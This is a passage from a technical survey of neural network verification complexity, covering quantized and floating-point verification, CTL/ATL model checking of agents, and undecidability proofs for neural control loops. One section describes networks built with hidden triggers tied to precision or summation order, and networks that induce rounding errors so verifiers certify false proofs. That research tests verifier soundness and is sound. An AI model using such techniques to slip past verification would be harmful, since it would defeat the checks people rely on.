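- it is continuous and is not a polynomial;
- at some point it is continuously differentiable and its slope is not zero;
- a program can compute it in polynomial time, along with a bound on its steepness over any bounded interval.

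Sigmoid, tanh, arctan and GELU, which is used in many language models, all qualify. The hardness carries over from ReLU networks with four units per layer, but requires two more units per layer. Ruan and colleagues had already claimed NP-completeness with a tolerance for a broad class of activation functions, but Sälzer and Lange faulted their hardness proof, so the new preprint does more than reduce the width.

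A tolerance thus turns a problem that might be undecidable into one that exponential search can solve. To get reliable approximations in practice, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, enclose each number between two machine numbers, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, with as many digits as the calculation requires. They use this arithmetic to bound a network's steepness, and prove that for differentiable networks the bounds can be made arbitrarily close to the true value. They classify their method as validated but not scalable, and recommend such methods mainly for checking faster ones.

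### Finitely many inputs are still too many

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a deployed network has only finitely many possible inputs. A program could try them all, which makes verification decidable for any activation function the computer can evaluate, including the sigmoid. But a 28-by-28 image with eight bits per pixel has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, which is too many to try in practice.

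Computers use two main formats for numbers. Fixed-point numbers have a fixed number of binary digits after the point. Floating-point numbers have significant digits and an exponent that moves the point, so they can be very large or very small. Engineers often quantize a trained network, which means converting it to fixed-point numbers of about eight bits, to save memory and energy. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) reports that Tesla designed one version of its Autopilot hardware for 8-bit networks.

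In these quantized networks, each unit adds up products of whole numbers, divides the sum by a power of two, rounds down, and limits the result to a fixed range. Suppose a unit divides by 8 and limits its output to between 0 and 15. A sum of 45 gives 5.625, which is rounded down to 5. A sum of 200 gives 25, which is reduced to 15, and a negative sum gives 0. The graph of this function is a staircase that can have 2ᴺ steps for N output bits, whereas a ReLU has two linear pieces, so methods that split each unit into its linear pieces become much less efficient.

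Rounding does not remove the NP-hardness. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) reuses the network that encodes a 3SAT formula. Its parameters are built from 0, ½ and 1, which common formats represent exactly, and its sums are small enough that the number of bits needed to prevent overflow is only logarithmic in the size of the formula. Membership in NP is simpler to prove than for real numbers, because the certificate is an input in machine numbers and one run of the network checks it, without activation patterns or linear programming. Reachability is NP-complete if the weights are already in the machine format and linear inequalities define the input region and the target.

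### Where PSPACE-hardness comes from

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which is probably much stronger than NP-hardness. They allow conditions on the individual bits of the output, called bit-vector specifications. These combine numbers with bitwise "and", "or" and "not" and test whether the results are equal.

Their proof starts from logic formulas in which every variable has a "for all" or a "there exists" in front of it. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The reduction relies on the fact that one long number can store a whole truth table. Take the formula

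for every u there is an e such that u and e differ.

The table has one position for each value of u. The variable u has the bits 01, and a correct choice of e has the bits 10. Two bitwise conditions, (u and e) = 00 and (u or e) = 11, check both positions at once. With k variables under "for all", the numbers need 2ᵏ bits. For k = 100 no computer could store them, but the problem description only has to include their width, 2¹⁰⁰, which takes 101 binary digits to write.

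Bitwise operations treat each position separately, which is not enough if the order of the quantifiers changes. In "there is an e such that for every u …", the value of e must not depend on u, so its bits have to be 00 or 11. Enforcing this requires comparing different positions. The network can do so with arithmetic, because carries and shifts move information between positions.

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the hardness to the quantized network, because deciding whether a bit-vector specification is satisfiable without the network is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute it to the specifications, because the problem stays in NP when the conditions are linear. The table combines their results. In the rows marked "stated width", the network has ordinary rational weights, and the problem concerns its behavior after rounding them to a format whose width is written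 in binary.

| Network | Conditions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | On bits, stated width | NP-complete |
| Already in the machine format | Linear or on bits | NP-complete |
| Rounded to a stated width | Linear | NP-complete |
| Rounded to a stated width, fixed-point | On bits | PSPACE-complete |
| Rounded to a stated width, floating-point with a constant exponent width | On bits | PSPACE-complete |
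| Rounded to a stated width, floating-point in general | On bits | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

PSPACE-hardness requires the network's arithmetic, conditions on single bits, and numbers exponentially longer than the description of the problem. If any one of these is missing, the problem is in NP. The result for linear conditions has a weaker proof than the others because it assumes that the weights can be rounded in polynomial time, but the weight ⅓ rounded to 2¹⁰⁰ binary places has 2¹⁰⁰ digits.

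Alsmann and colleagues obtain the matching upper bound with a method similar to adding long numbers on paper, where one works column by column from the right and only needs to remember the carry. Their procedure reads the network's inputs and outputs the same way, one bit at a time. It stores the current position, the carries, and a guess about which ReLUs are on and how each result is rounded, and it computes the digits of the weights as needed. This takes polynomial memory even if the numbers are exponentially long.

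Floating-point addition is harder because the program first has to line up two numbers with different exponents. The distance between their digits can be exponentially large, and the program would have to store all the digits in between. If the exponent has a constant width, this distance is bounded. Single precision and the shorter bfloat16, for example, both use eight exponent bits and differ only in their number of significant digits. Whether the general case is NEXPTIME-complete is open.

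Real hardware uses numbers of at most a few dozen bits, so the NP-completeness result describes deployed networks better than the PSPACE-hardness result does. Tools for quantized networks could handle only much smaller networks than tools for real arithmetic could. The many steps in each unit's function seem a more likely reason than PSPACE-hardness, which Henzinger and colleagues suggested, because the hardness proof needs exponentially many bits and those quantized networks use four to eight. Henzinger and colleagues also made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster by fixing some values in advance, using as few bits as possible for each variable and removing redundant parts of the calculation.

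### When the proof is right and the program is wrong

Most verifiers prove statements about the network with exact arithmetic. The program can still break the property. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 the next number they can represent is 16,777,218. Suppose that a unit computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

from left to right, and that every output of at least ½ is safe. The exact result is 1, so the network is safe. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two machine numbers and is rounded to 2²⁴. The program then subtracts 2²⁴ and outputs 0. It violates the property on every input, although the proof contains no error. In double precision, with 53 significant digits, the result is 1.

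The order of the operations matters too. If the single-precision program computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first and then adds 1, it outputs 1. Software libraries and processors add up long sums in different orders, and parallel hardware may not use the same order every time.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used such differences to find inputs that the floating-point program misclassifies, although a verifier had proven the exact network robust there. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed networks that cause rounding errors inside the verifier's own MILP solver, so that the verifier reports a false proof. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, as in the method of Zhou and colleagues, prevents errors inside the verifier, but it does not help with the sum above, because 1 is the correct answer for the exact network.

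Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they modified a classifier of handwritten digits to give wrong answers when it detects a certain precision or order of summation. The network normally classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly, but only 0.11% when the hidden behavior is active. With one of the modified networks, running the same software on the same GPU, accuracy was 0.11% when images were processed one at a time and 98.11% when they were processed in batches of ten.

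They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images. The configurations included β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN. A configuration passed a test if it never certified the modified network as robust.

| What triggers the hidden behavior | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| A precision different from the verifier's | 0 of 10 |
| Order of summation, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
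| Order of summation, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
| Order of summation, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

The hardest trigger never activated in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so that result shows that a guarantee is missing more than it shows a practical attack. An attacker has to build all these networks deliberately, so the experiment also does not measure how often rounding invalidates the proof for an ordinary network. However, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner observed in 2020 that quantization can change whether a network found in practice satisfies its specification, and Szász and colleagues cite later work that produced misclassifications just by reordering operations.

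If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rules are known and fixed, a verifier can follow the same steps as the program. Interval propagation with outward rounding then covers every output the program can produce. If the order is unknown, verifying even a single input is difficult, because the verifier must find the smallest and largest results any order could give. Sorting the numbers does not always find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard, because a very similar problem is.

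Reachability remains in NP even when the order of summation is unknown, because a certificate can include the order of every sum along with the input, and can be checked by carrying out the sums in that order. Searching over the possible orders can still make a verifier much slower.

Recent research analyzes the floating-point program directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* treats the network as software, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates based on steepness for floating-point programs. Networks can also be deployed in fixed-point arithmetic. Adding fixed-point numbers is exact unless the result overflows, so the order of the additions no longer matters, and a verifier can bound the remaining rounding errors.

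## Model checking agents with finitely many states

An image classifier that reads finite-precision numbers has finitely many possible inputs, but far too many to list. Some agents have so few states that a program can list them all and run the network on each one. The program must then work out what the agent may do over many steps. Model checking does this by automatically deciding whether a model of a system satisfies a formula about its behavior over time.

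### A walk across a frozen lake

The frozen lake is a small exercise for learning agents. It uses a 3-by-3 grid with tiles numbered row by row. An agent starts at tile 1 and tries to reach tile 9. Tiles 3 and 7 are holes. At each step the agent chooses left, right, up or down. Because the ice is slippery, it may instead move in either perpendicular direction. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

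A neural network chooses the direction. Its only input is the current tile, so nine forward passes, one per tile, reveal everything it will ever do. Suppose it gives these answers on the seven tiles without holes:

| Tile | Chosen direction | Possible next tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | left | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | up | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | right | 2, 6, 8 |
| 6 | down | 5, 6, 9 |
| 8 | right | 5, 8, 9 |
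| 9 | down | 8, 9 |

The model represents the network only by these stored answers, so the network's depth and activation function affect only how long the nine passes take. Despite rounding, the proof also holds for the deployed program as long as the program gives the same nine answers.

To find every tile the agent can reach, a program starts with tile 1 and keeps adding possible next tiles:

- after one step, {1, 2, 4};
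- after two, {1, 2, 4, 5};
- after three, {1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8};
- after four, {1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9}.

A fifth step adds nothing, so the set is complete. It contains neither hole, which proves that the agent never falls in, however long it walks. This is because the network moves the agent directly away from the hole on every tile next to one, as the table shows, and the ice never reverses a move.

The agent may still never reach the goal. On tile 1 it heads down, but at every step it can slip left against the edge of the grid and stay in place. If the three outcomes of a move are equally likely, such a walk has probability zero, and the agent takes 16.5 steps on average to first reach tile 9. But this model has no probabilities, so a guarantee must hold on every possible walk.

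### Growing and shrinking sets

CTL is a logic for statements about possible futures. Its formulas combine A ("on all futures") or E ("on some future") with a temporal operator, such as X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually") or G ("always"). At tile 1, AG(no hole) is true, AF(goal) is false and EF(goal) is true. Formulas can also contain other formulas. For example, AG EF(goal) means that wherever the agent goes, it can still reach the goal, which is also true at tile 1.

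A model checker computes the set of all states where a formula holds. For the four operators in the table, it starts with the states where p holds and repeats one operation until the set stops changing.

| Formula | Operation to repeat |
|---|---|
| EF p | Add every state with at least one successor in the set |
| AF p | Add every state whose successors are all in the set |
| EG p | Remove every state with no successor in the set |
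| AG p | Remove every state with a successor outside the set |

For EF(goal), the set starts as {9} and gains tiles 6 and 8, then 5, then 2 and 4, and finally 1. For AF(goal), it also starts as {9} but never grows, because tiles 6 and 8 both have successors other than 9. For EF(hole), it starts as {3, 7} and again never grows, because no other tile leads into a hole. Searching backward from the holes proves safety in one round, whereas the forward search took four steps to find all the reachable tiles.

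Each set only grows or only shrinks, so in a model with N states it changes at most N times. Scanning all M transitions in every round could take about N·M steps, so the checker uses counters instead. For AF p, it stores how many successors of each state are still missing from the set. When a state joins the set, the checker lowers the counter of each of its predecessors by one and adds any predecessor whose counter reaches zero. It therefore handles each transition only once. The other operators work similarly.

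The checker evaluates a formula from the inside out. A formula of length ℓ has at most ℓ parts, so the total time is proportional to M·ℓ. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm with this running time, linear in both the formula and the state graph. The seven tiles have 20 transitions between them, so checking AG EF(goal) takes roughly 40 steps.

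### Several agents and their strategies

Researchers mainly use two kinds of finite model for several agents. In an interpreted system, each agent has

- a set of local states;
- a set of actions;
- a protocol, which lists the actions available in each local state;
- a rule that computes its next local state from the current one and everyone's actions.

A global state consists of one local state for each agent, with the environment counted as an additional agent. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to agents that observe their surroundings through neural networks and may have infinitely many local states. Because an agent has access only to its own local state, formulas can also express knowledge. An agent knows p if p holds in every reachable global state in which its local state is the same as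 in the current one.

The other kind of model is the concurrent game structure, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) introduced in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. In each state, every player chooses one of finitely many moves, and the combination of moves determines the next state. A concurrent game structure with a single player is an ordinary CTL model.

ATL extends CTL with formulas about groups of players. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p means that the players in C have a strategy that eventually makes p true, whatever the others do. If C is empty, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means "in every future", and if C contains every player, it means "in some future".

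On the frozen lake, we can treat the walker and the ice as two players. The walker chooses among four directions, and the ice determines which of the three outcomes occurs. ATL can then express whether some policy would work, rather than whether the network's policy does. The algorithm still grows or shrinks a set of states, but at each step it finds the states from which the coalition can force the next state into the set.

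To check whether the walker can avoid the holes forever, the algorithm starts with the seven tiles that have no hole. It removes none of them, because each has a direction that keeps the walker on these seven tiles however it slips on the ice. On tiles 2, 4, 6 and 8 only the network's choice is safe, while on tiles 1, 5 and 9 all four directions are. So of the 16,384 ways to assign a direction to each of the seven tiles, 64 keep the walker out of the holes forever, whichever of these tiles it starts on.

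To check whether any policy can guarantee that the walker reaches the goal, the algorithm starts with the set {9}. On tiles 6 and 8, every direction can lead to a tile other than 9, so the set does not grow. No policy can therefore guarantee reaching the goal from tile 1, and retraining the network would not help.

Sometimes a coalition cannot force an outcome and its opponents cannot prevent it. Suppose that two players each choose 1 or 2 at the same time, and p becomes true if their choices match. Neither player alone can force or prevent p.

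Alur and colleagues show that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to m·ℓ, where m is the total number of move combinations across all states. Their proof adds an extra state for each joint choice the coalition can make. The coalition first moves to one of these extra states, and the opponents then choose the next ordinary state. The counter method works on this enlarged model. It adds an ordinary state to the set as soon as one of its extra states is in the set, and an extra state once all its successors are.

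This bound assumes perfect information, meaning that every player always sees the whole state. It also depends implicitly on the number of players. Ten players with four moves each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of moves in a single state.

### Explicit and succinct models

The polynomial running times apply to explicit models, which list all states and transitions. Engineers usually write succinct models instead, which consist of variables and rules for changing them. A succinct model with n true-or-false variables can describe 2ⁿ states.

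Adding agents has the same effect. Suppose ten walkers each cross a separate lake. The description is only ten times as long as for one walker, but there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, global states, and a state can have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 successors. Each additional agent multiplies the number of global states by its own number of local states. This growth is called the state explosion problem. Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, writes that in practice it limits model checking to systems with few components.

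The complexity classes change accordingly when the input is a succinct model.

| Logic | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL with knowledge | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL with perfect information | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |

Lomuscio and Raimondi proved the PSPACE result for CTL with knowledge in 2006. Polynomial memory is enough because the checker does not have to store the whole model. For EF p, it can guess a walk one state at a time, keeping only the current state and a step counter. A standard theorem turns this guessing into a systematic search that also uses polynomial memory. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because n variables can represent the memory of any program that uses n bits, and the model's rules can simulate the program's steps. Deciding whether the model can reach a given state then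 amounts to deciding whether the program accepts its input.

Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge proved in 2006 that model checking ATL is EXPTIME-complete when models are written in a language called simple reactive modules. Exponential time is enough to write out the explicit model and run the polynomial-time algorithm on it. The problem is EXPTIME-hard because it can express games where two opposing agents take turns choosing the steps of a program with polynomial memory, and every problem in EXPTIME can be encoded as such a game. Model checking ATL on these succinct models therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

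The complexity also depends on the modeling language. According to Alur and colleagues, for some descriptions with Boolean variables, finding the states from which a coalition can force the next state into a given set may take nondeterministic exponential time (NEXPTIME), even with only two players.

These distinctions affect any comparison with neural network verification, because a network's weights are a succinct description of a function. Given a list of a finite-precision network's outputs for every possible input, checking that none is forbidden would take time proportional to the length of the list. The NP-completeness of reachability is measured against the size of the network's description, while the polynomial running time of CTL model checking is measured against the size of an explicitly listed model. Kouvaros also points out that testing a basic condition, such as whether a tile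 is a hole, takes constant time in a traditional model, whereas for an agent with real-valued observations it can require computing a network's output region.

Engineers of robot swarms may want a proof that holds for every number of agents, which means there are infinitely many models to check. This problem is undecidable in general. But some kinds of system have a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking all systems up to that size is enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio showed how to compute a cutoff whenever all agents act in lockstep. Their tool MCMAS-P used this method to verify gathering and foraging algorithms for robot swarms of any size.

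### Agents that do not see everything

With perfect information, a checker can choose the best move in each state separately. This doesn't work if an agent cannot tell some states apart, because the agent has to make the same move in all of them.

Suppose that fog makes tiles 2 and 4 of the frozen lake look the same, and that the walker has no memory. Left is the only safe direction on tile 2, and up is the only one on tile 4, so no single choice is safe on both. A walker that starts at tile 1 can still avoid the holes by never visiting tile 2. It goes left on tile 1, up whenever it sees "2 or 4", right on tile 8 and down everywhere else. Whether "up" is a good choice in the fog depends on what the walker does on tiles 1 and 5, so a checker has to consider the whole strategy.

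A small game shows that finding such a strategy can be as hard as 3SAT. An opponent picks a clause of a formula, and the agent picks a literal in that clause. The agent then sees only the literal's variable and must choose a value for it. It wins if the value makes the literal true. An agent without memory always gives the same value for the same variable, so it can win against every choice of clause exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An agent that remembers the literal can always win, even if the formula is unsatisfiable, by answering "true" if it picked the variable itself and "false" if it picked the negation.

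If agents have no memory and the model is explicit, deciding whether a coalition has a strategy for one given goal is also in NP. A certificate lists each agent's move for each possible observation. Once these moves are fixed, checking the goal is an ordinary CTL model-checking problem.

Model checking is harder still when agents have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have seen. An agent that has seen part of each past state can work out the set of states it might be in now, and N states have 2ᴺ subsets. Alur and colleagues prove that model checking is EXPTIME-complete for formulas in which each strategy belongs to a single agent. When several agents cooperate but observe different things, the problem is undecidable, a result they credit to Mihalis Yannakakis. Each agent may have to take into account what the others have seen, and these histories can grow without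 limit.

The number of states is therefore a poor guide to decidability. This strategy problem is undecidable even though the model has finitely many states, while reachability for a ReLU network is decidable over infinitely many inputs.

Allowing only simple strategies can make the search manageable. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, study strategies that consist of an ordered list of rules with a limited total length. On the frozen lake without fog, one safe strategy of this kind is "on tile 2 go left, on tile 4 go up, on tile 8 go right, otherwise go down". Checking a single list is fast, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the permitted length, so Aruta and colleagues let a language model propose a list and a model checker test it. On their benchmark, this gave the correct outcome in 92%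 of cases, with models of up to 50 states and coalitions of up to 11 agents. A strategy that passes the check is guaranteed to work, but a failed search does not prove that no strategy exists.

### Decision diagrams and two tools

About ten years after the invention of model checking, Clarke, Grumberg and Long wrote in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that the first programs could handle only a few thousand states, but that this number had since risen dramatically. Much of the progress came from representing sets of states without listing their members.

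A binary decision diagram represents a set as a flowchart of yes/no questions. Each question concerns one variable, the variables appear in the same order on every path, and the diagram merges identical parts. For example, the set of all states of 100 switches in which an even number are on has 2⁹⁹ members, about 6 × 10²⁹. Its diagram needs only 199 questions, because the only information carried from one switch to the next is whether the count so far is even or odd.

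A model checker can take unions and intersections of sets directly on the diagrams, and it can compute all predecessors of a set from a diagram of the transitions. The algorithms for CTL and ATL stay the same, but each round now handles a whole set at once.

A diagram's size can depend heavily on the order of its questions. To test whether two 30-bit numbers are equal, 90 questions are enough if the diagram compares the numbers bit by bit. If all the questions about the first number come before those about the second, the diagram needs more than a billion, because it needs a separate branch for each possible value of the first number. Some sets have no small diagram in any order, so although decision diagrams often help with state explosion, they do not remove the worst-case hardness of succinct models.

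MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, uses such diagrams. Its input describes each agent's local states, actions, protocol and transitions, and MCMAS builds the diagrams for the combined system. It checks formulas about time, knowledge and strategies. Akintunde and colleagues describe its strategies as memoryless and based on incomplete information.

ATL\*AS, a tool from 2025, checks formulas in ATL\*, an extension of ATL that allows more complex goals. For example, ATL\* can express that a single strategy ensures that whenever a process is waiting for a shared resource, it eventually stops waiting. Alur and colleagues prove that ATL\* model checking can take doubly exponential time, even on explicit models, but takes time polynomial in the model's size if the formula's length is bounded.

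*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) uses this waiting property to compare its tool with MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of MCMAS for a logic that includes ATL\*.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 1.63 seconds | 3.96 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 seconds | 234 seconds |
| 5 | 113 | 6.85 seconds | 4,339 seconds |
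| 6 | 257 | 21.4 seconds | 60,851 seconds |

With six processes, the MCMAS extension took almost 17 hours for a model with only 257 states, about 2,800 times as long as ATL\*AS. The long running times come from the complex strategic goal and the way the tool handles it, so they do not indicate how fast MCMAS is on plain CTL or ATL. In the table, each additional process more than doubles the number of states, which is a small-scale example of state explosion. All five counts fit the formula (n + 2)·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, which would give about 17 billion states for 30 processes.

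Other experiments with ATL\*AS used systems that stop after a limited number of steps, which are easier to check. The tool has one version that lists all states and another that uses decision diagrams. In a model of agents that control a counter, the first took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the second handled more than three million states in less than an hour and a half. But even on a model with only about 1,000 states, every run failed once the formula contained 19 or more nested goals, because every program for translating the formula into an automaton ran out of resources.

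A more realistic example in the paper models a cyberattack on five servers. One attacker tries to take them over, and two defenders with a shared budget try to stop it. The tool checked versions with more than a million states in under an hour. It also computed the smallest budget the defenders need to keep a server from remaining compromised after ten steps. This budget ranged from 10 to 14 units, depending on how the defenders judge suspicious activity.

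Real defenders would see only what their monitoring detects, but the problem would be undecidable if defenders had incomplete information and their strategies could use memory. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli therefore let the defenders' strategies depend on the full state and restrict which actions are available at each level of suspicion. Real defenders might need a larger budget than the tool computed because they see less.

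## Neural agents acting over time, and two aircraft avoiding a collision

A model checker can list every state of the frozen lake, but it cannot list every state of an aircraft whose pilot follows a neural advisory system, because altitudes and climb rates are real numbers. Each advisory also changes the numbers that the network receives a second later. A proof therefore has to cover infinitely many starting points over many steps, and its difficulty depends mainly on whether the number of steps is bounded.

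### An agent in a loop with its environment

A neural agent-environment system consists of

- states, each a list of real numbers;
- an agent, which is a ReLU network or a piecewise linear combination of several, and which maps the current state to an action;
- an environment, which maps the state and the action to at most b possible next states, each a piecewise linear function of the two;
- a set of initial states, described by linear inequalities.

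The b possible next states represent everything the agent cannot control, like the slippery ice. The agent has no memory. Properties are CTL formulas whose basic conditions are linear inequalities, such as "the altitude difference is more than 100 feet".

### A Turing machine in two real numbers

Akintunde and colleagues use a logic whose formulas cover a limited number of steps, because the problem is undecidable without a limit. No program can determine, for every such system, whether it ever reaches a given set of states.

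The proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step it reads the symbol under its head, writes a new one, changes its state and moves one cell left or right. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether that machine eventually halts.

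Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, with 0 for a blank cell. The system's state then needs only four numbers: the machine's internal state q, the symbol under the head, and two decimals L and R. The digits of L are the symbols to the left of the head, starting with the nearest, and the digits of R are those to the right. To write a symbol w and move right, the system computes

- new L = (w + L)/10;
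- new symbol under the head = first digit of R;
- new R = 10R − that digit.

For example, if L = 0.12 and R = 0.21, then writing 1 and moving right changes L to 0.112 and R to 0.1, and puts the symbol 2 under the head.

Most of this is affine, apart from a choice between finitely many cases for q and the symbol. The remaining operation, reading the first digit, jumps from one whole number to the next, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. The restriction to the digits 0, 1 and 2 solves this problem. The number x = 10R is always 0, 1 or 2 plus less than 0.23, so the network may output anything in the gaps between these ranges. One formula that works is

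digit = 2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 1)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 4)).

For x = 2.1 the inner ReLUs output 5.3 and 2.3, both outer ReLUs output 0, and the digit is 2.

Each step of the system thus corresponds to one step of the machine, and the system reaches a state in which q is the final state exactly when the machine halts. A program that could decide reachability could therefore also decide whether the machine halts.

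Either the environment can do this calculation while the agent's network outputs a constant, or the network can compute the next state and the environment can use it unchanged. The undecidability arises because a real number can store an unlimited number of digits. Neither a continuum of inputs nor branching causes it, since in both cases the system has a single initial state and only one possible future. If a computer rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, the system has finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle.

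### How the time limit is written

Bournez and colleagues study the simplest such loop, a repeated network with four ReLUs per layer. Its four numbers stay between 0 and 1, and the problem is to decide whether some starting point in one box leads into another box within T rounds. The methods for a single network give three upper bounds.

- If one writes T as T tally marks, T copies of the network in a row form a feedforward network of polynomial size. Its activation pattern is a short certificate, so the problem is in NP.
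- If one writes T in binary, the same certificate can have exponential length, so the problem is in NEXPTIME.
- Without a limit, a program can try one round, two rounds and so on. It finds a path to the target if there is one, but otherwise runs forever.

Bournez and colleagues prove that the first two cases are complete for their classes and that the last is undecidable. Their network also simulates a Turing machine, but the machine's input is unknown and is encoded in the digits of the starting point. Verification then means deciding whether any input makes the machine accept within the time limit. When T is written in binary, the relevant input can be exponentially long. If the starting point were known, a program could run the network for T rounds in exponential time. Allowing any input raises the class from EXPTIME to NEXPTIME.

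The network's first coordinate stores the left part of the tape, the second stores the machine's internal state followed by the right part of the tape, and the third is scratch space. The base-4 digits 1 and 3 represent the tape symbols, again to leave gaps between the possible values.

### Flagging invalid encodings

A box of starting points contains many numbers that encode no tape. For example, 0.6 is 0.2121… in base 4, which contains the forbidden digit 2. From such a point, the simulation computes something meaningless. It might enter the target region even if the machine accepts no input, and the reduction would then give the wrong answer.

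Bournez and colleagues show that adding a first layer to turn every invalid number into a valid one cannot solve this problem. The valid encodings are separated by gaps, and a continuous function on a box cannot jump across a gap. Any continuous function from a box to the valid encodings is therefore constant.

Their network detects invalid digits instead of correcting them, using the fourth coordinate as a flag. Before the simulated machine reads a digit of a number x, the network sets z = 4x and computes

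err(z) = ReLU(3 − z − ReLU(5 − 2z − ReLU(2 − z + ReLU(1 − z)))).

This is 0 if z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, which means the first digit is 1 or 3. It is positive for every other z from 0 to 4. For x = 0.6, z is 2.4, the two innermost ReLUs output 0, the next outputs 0.2, and the error is 3 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The fourth coordinate starts at 0. In every round, the network replaces it with the larger of its current value and the new error, so once it rises above 0, it never returns to 0. The target region requires it to be exactly 0.

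A finite ReLU network cannot check all the digits of a number at once, because the valid encodings have infinitely many gaps between them, but it only has to check each digit before the machine reads it. If a run reaches the target, every digit the machine read was valid. The unread digits did not affect the run, so replacing them with valid ones gives a real input that the machine accepts.

The flag is essential for the NP and NEXPTIME results, where the starting point ranges over a region. The undecidability proof does not need the flag because it starts from a single valid encoding. The proof also works for one fixed network, because a universal Turing machine can run any program stored on its tape. The corresponding network has four ReLUs per layer and a fixed depth, and no program can decide for every starting point whether this network ever reaches its target.

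Siegelmann and Sontag had already simulated Turing machines with recurrent networks in the 1990s, but their construction worked only when the inputs were valid encodings. These results need an exact simulation because each move along the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an initial error grows by a factor of about 10¹⁸ after 30 moves. Bournez and colleagues believe the problem becomes easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, but they have not proved this.

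### Looking only a few steps ahead

Many practical questions have a time limit, such as whether two aircraft will be safely apart five seconds from now. Bounded CTL attaches a number of steps k to each temporal operator. AGᵏ(safe) means that every future stays safe for k steps, and EFᵏ(goal) means that some future reaches the goal within k steps. Such a formula covers only finitely many steps, so one can translate the question into a MILP.

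The program searches for an initial state that breaks the property. For each i from 1 to b, a set of constraints Cᵢ(x, y) expresses the condition that y is the i-th possible successor of state x. These constraints include a 0-1 variable for every ReLU in the agent's network. The two basic operators have different translations.

- "Some successor satisfies p" adds b further 0-1 variables, exactly one of which must be 1. That variable switches on its own Cᵢ(x, y), and the program needs only one copy of the constraints for p.
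- "All successors satisfy p" includes C₁(x, y₁) to C_b(x, y_b) at the same time. Each of the b successors needs its own copy of the constraints for p.

If p itself begins with "all successors", each copy contains b more copies. With b = 3 and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states at the last step and 88,572 transitions in total, and each transition has its own copy of the network. Ten nested "some successor" operators need only 30 transitions.

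The program describes a violation of the property being checked. If the property is that every future is safe, a violation is a single unsafe future, so the program stays small. If the property is that some future reaches the goal, the program has to describe an initial state from which all futures miss it, and it grows exponentially.

An alternative is to create a separate, smaller MILP for every sequence of choices. There can be exponentially many of these MILPs, but several processors can solve them in parallel, and the search ends as soon as it finds a solution to one of them.

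Akintunde and colleagues built VENMAS, a tool that offers both methods. On the frozen lake, with a network of two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, it verified that the walker avoids the holes for up to ten steps. The single large program became much slower from six steps onward. A walker that heads down from tile 5 can end up on tile 4, 6 or 8. The interval bounds on the nine coordinates then allow it to be partly on all three tiles, and these impossible states make the bounds in later steps even looser. Explicit model checking needs nine runs of the same network to prove safety for every number of steps, so the MILP translation is a poor choice when there are few enough states to list.

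### How hard bounded properties are

For one agent, verifying bounded safety is coNP-complete, as is verifying a single network. A violation has a short certificate that specifies the environment's choice at each step and the network's activation pattern each time it runs.

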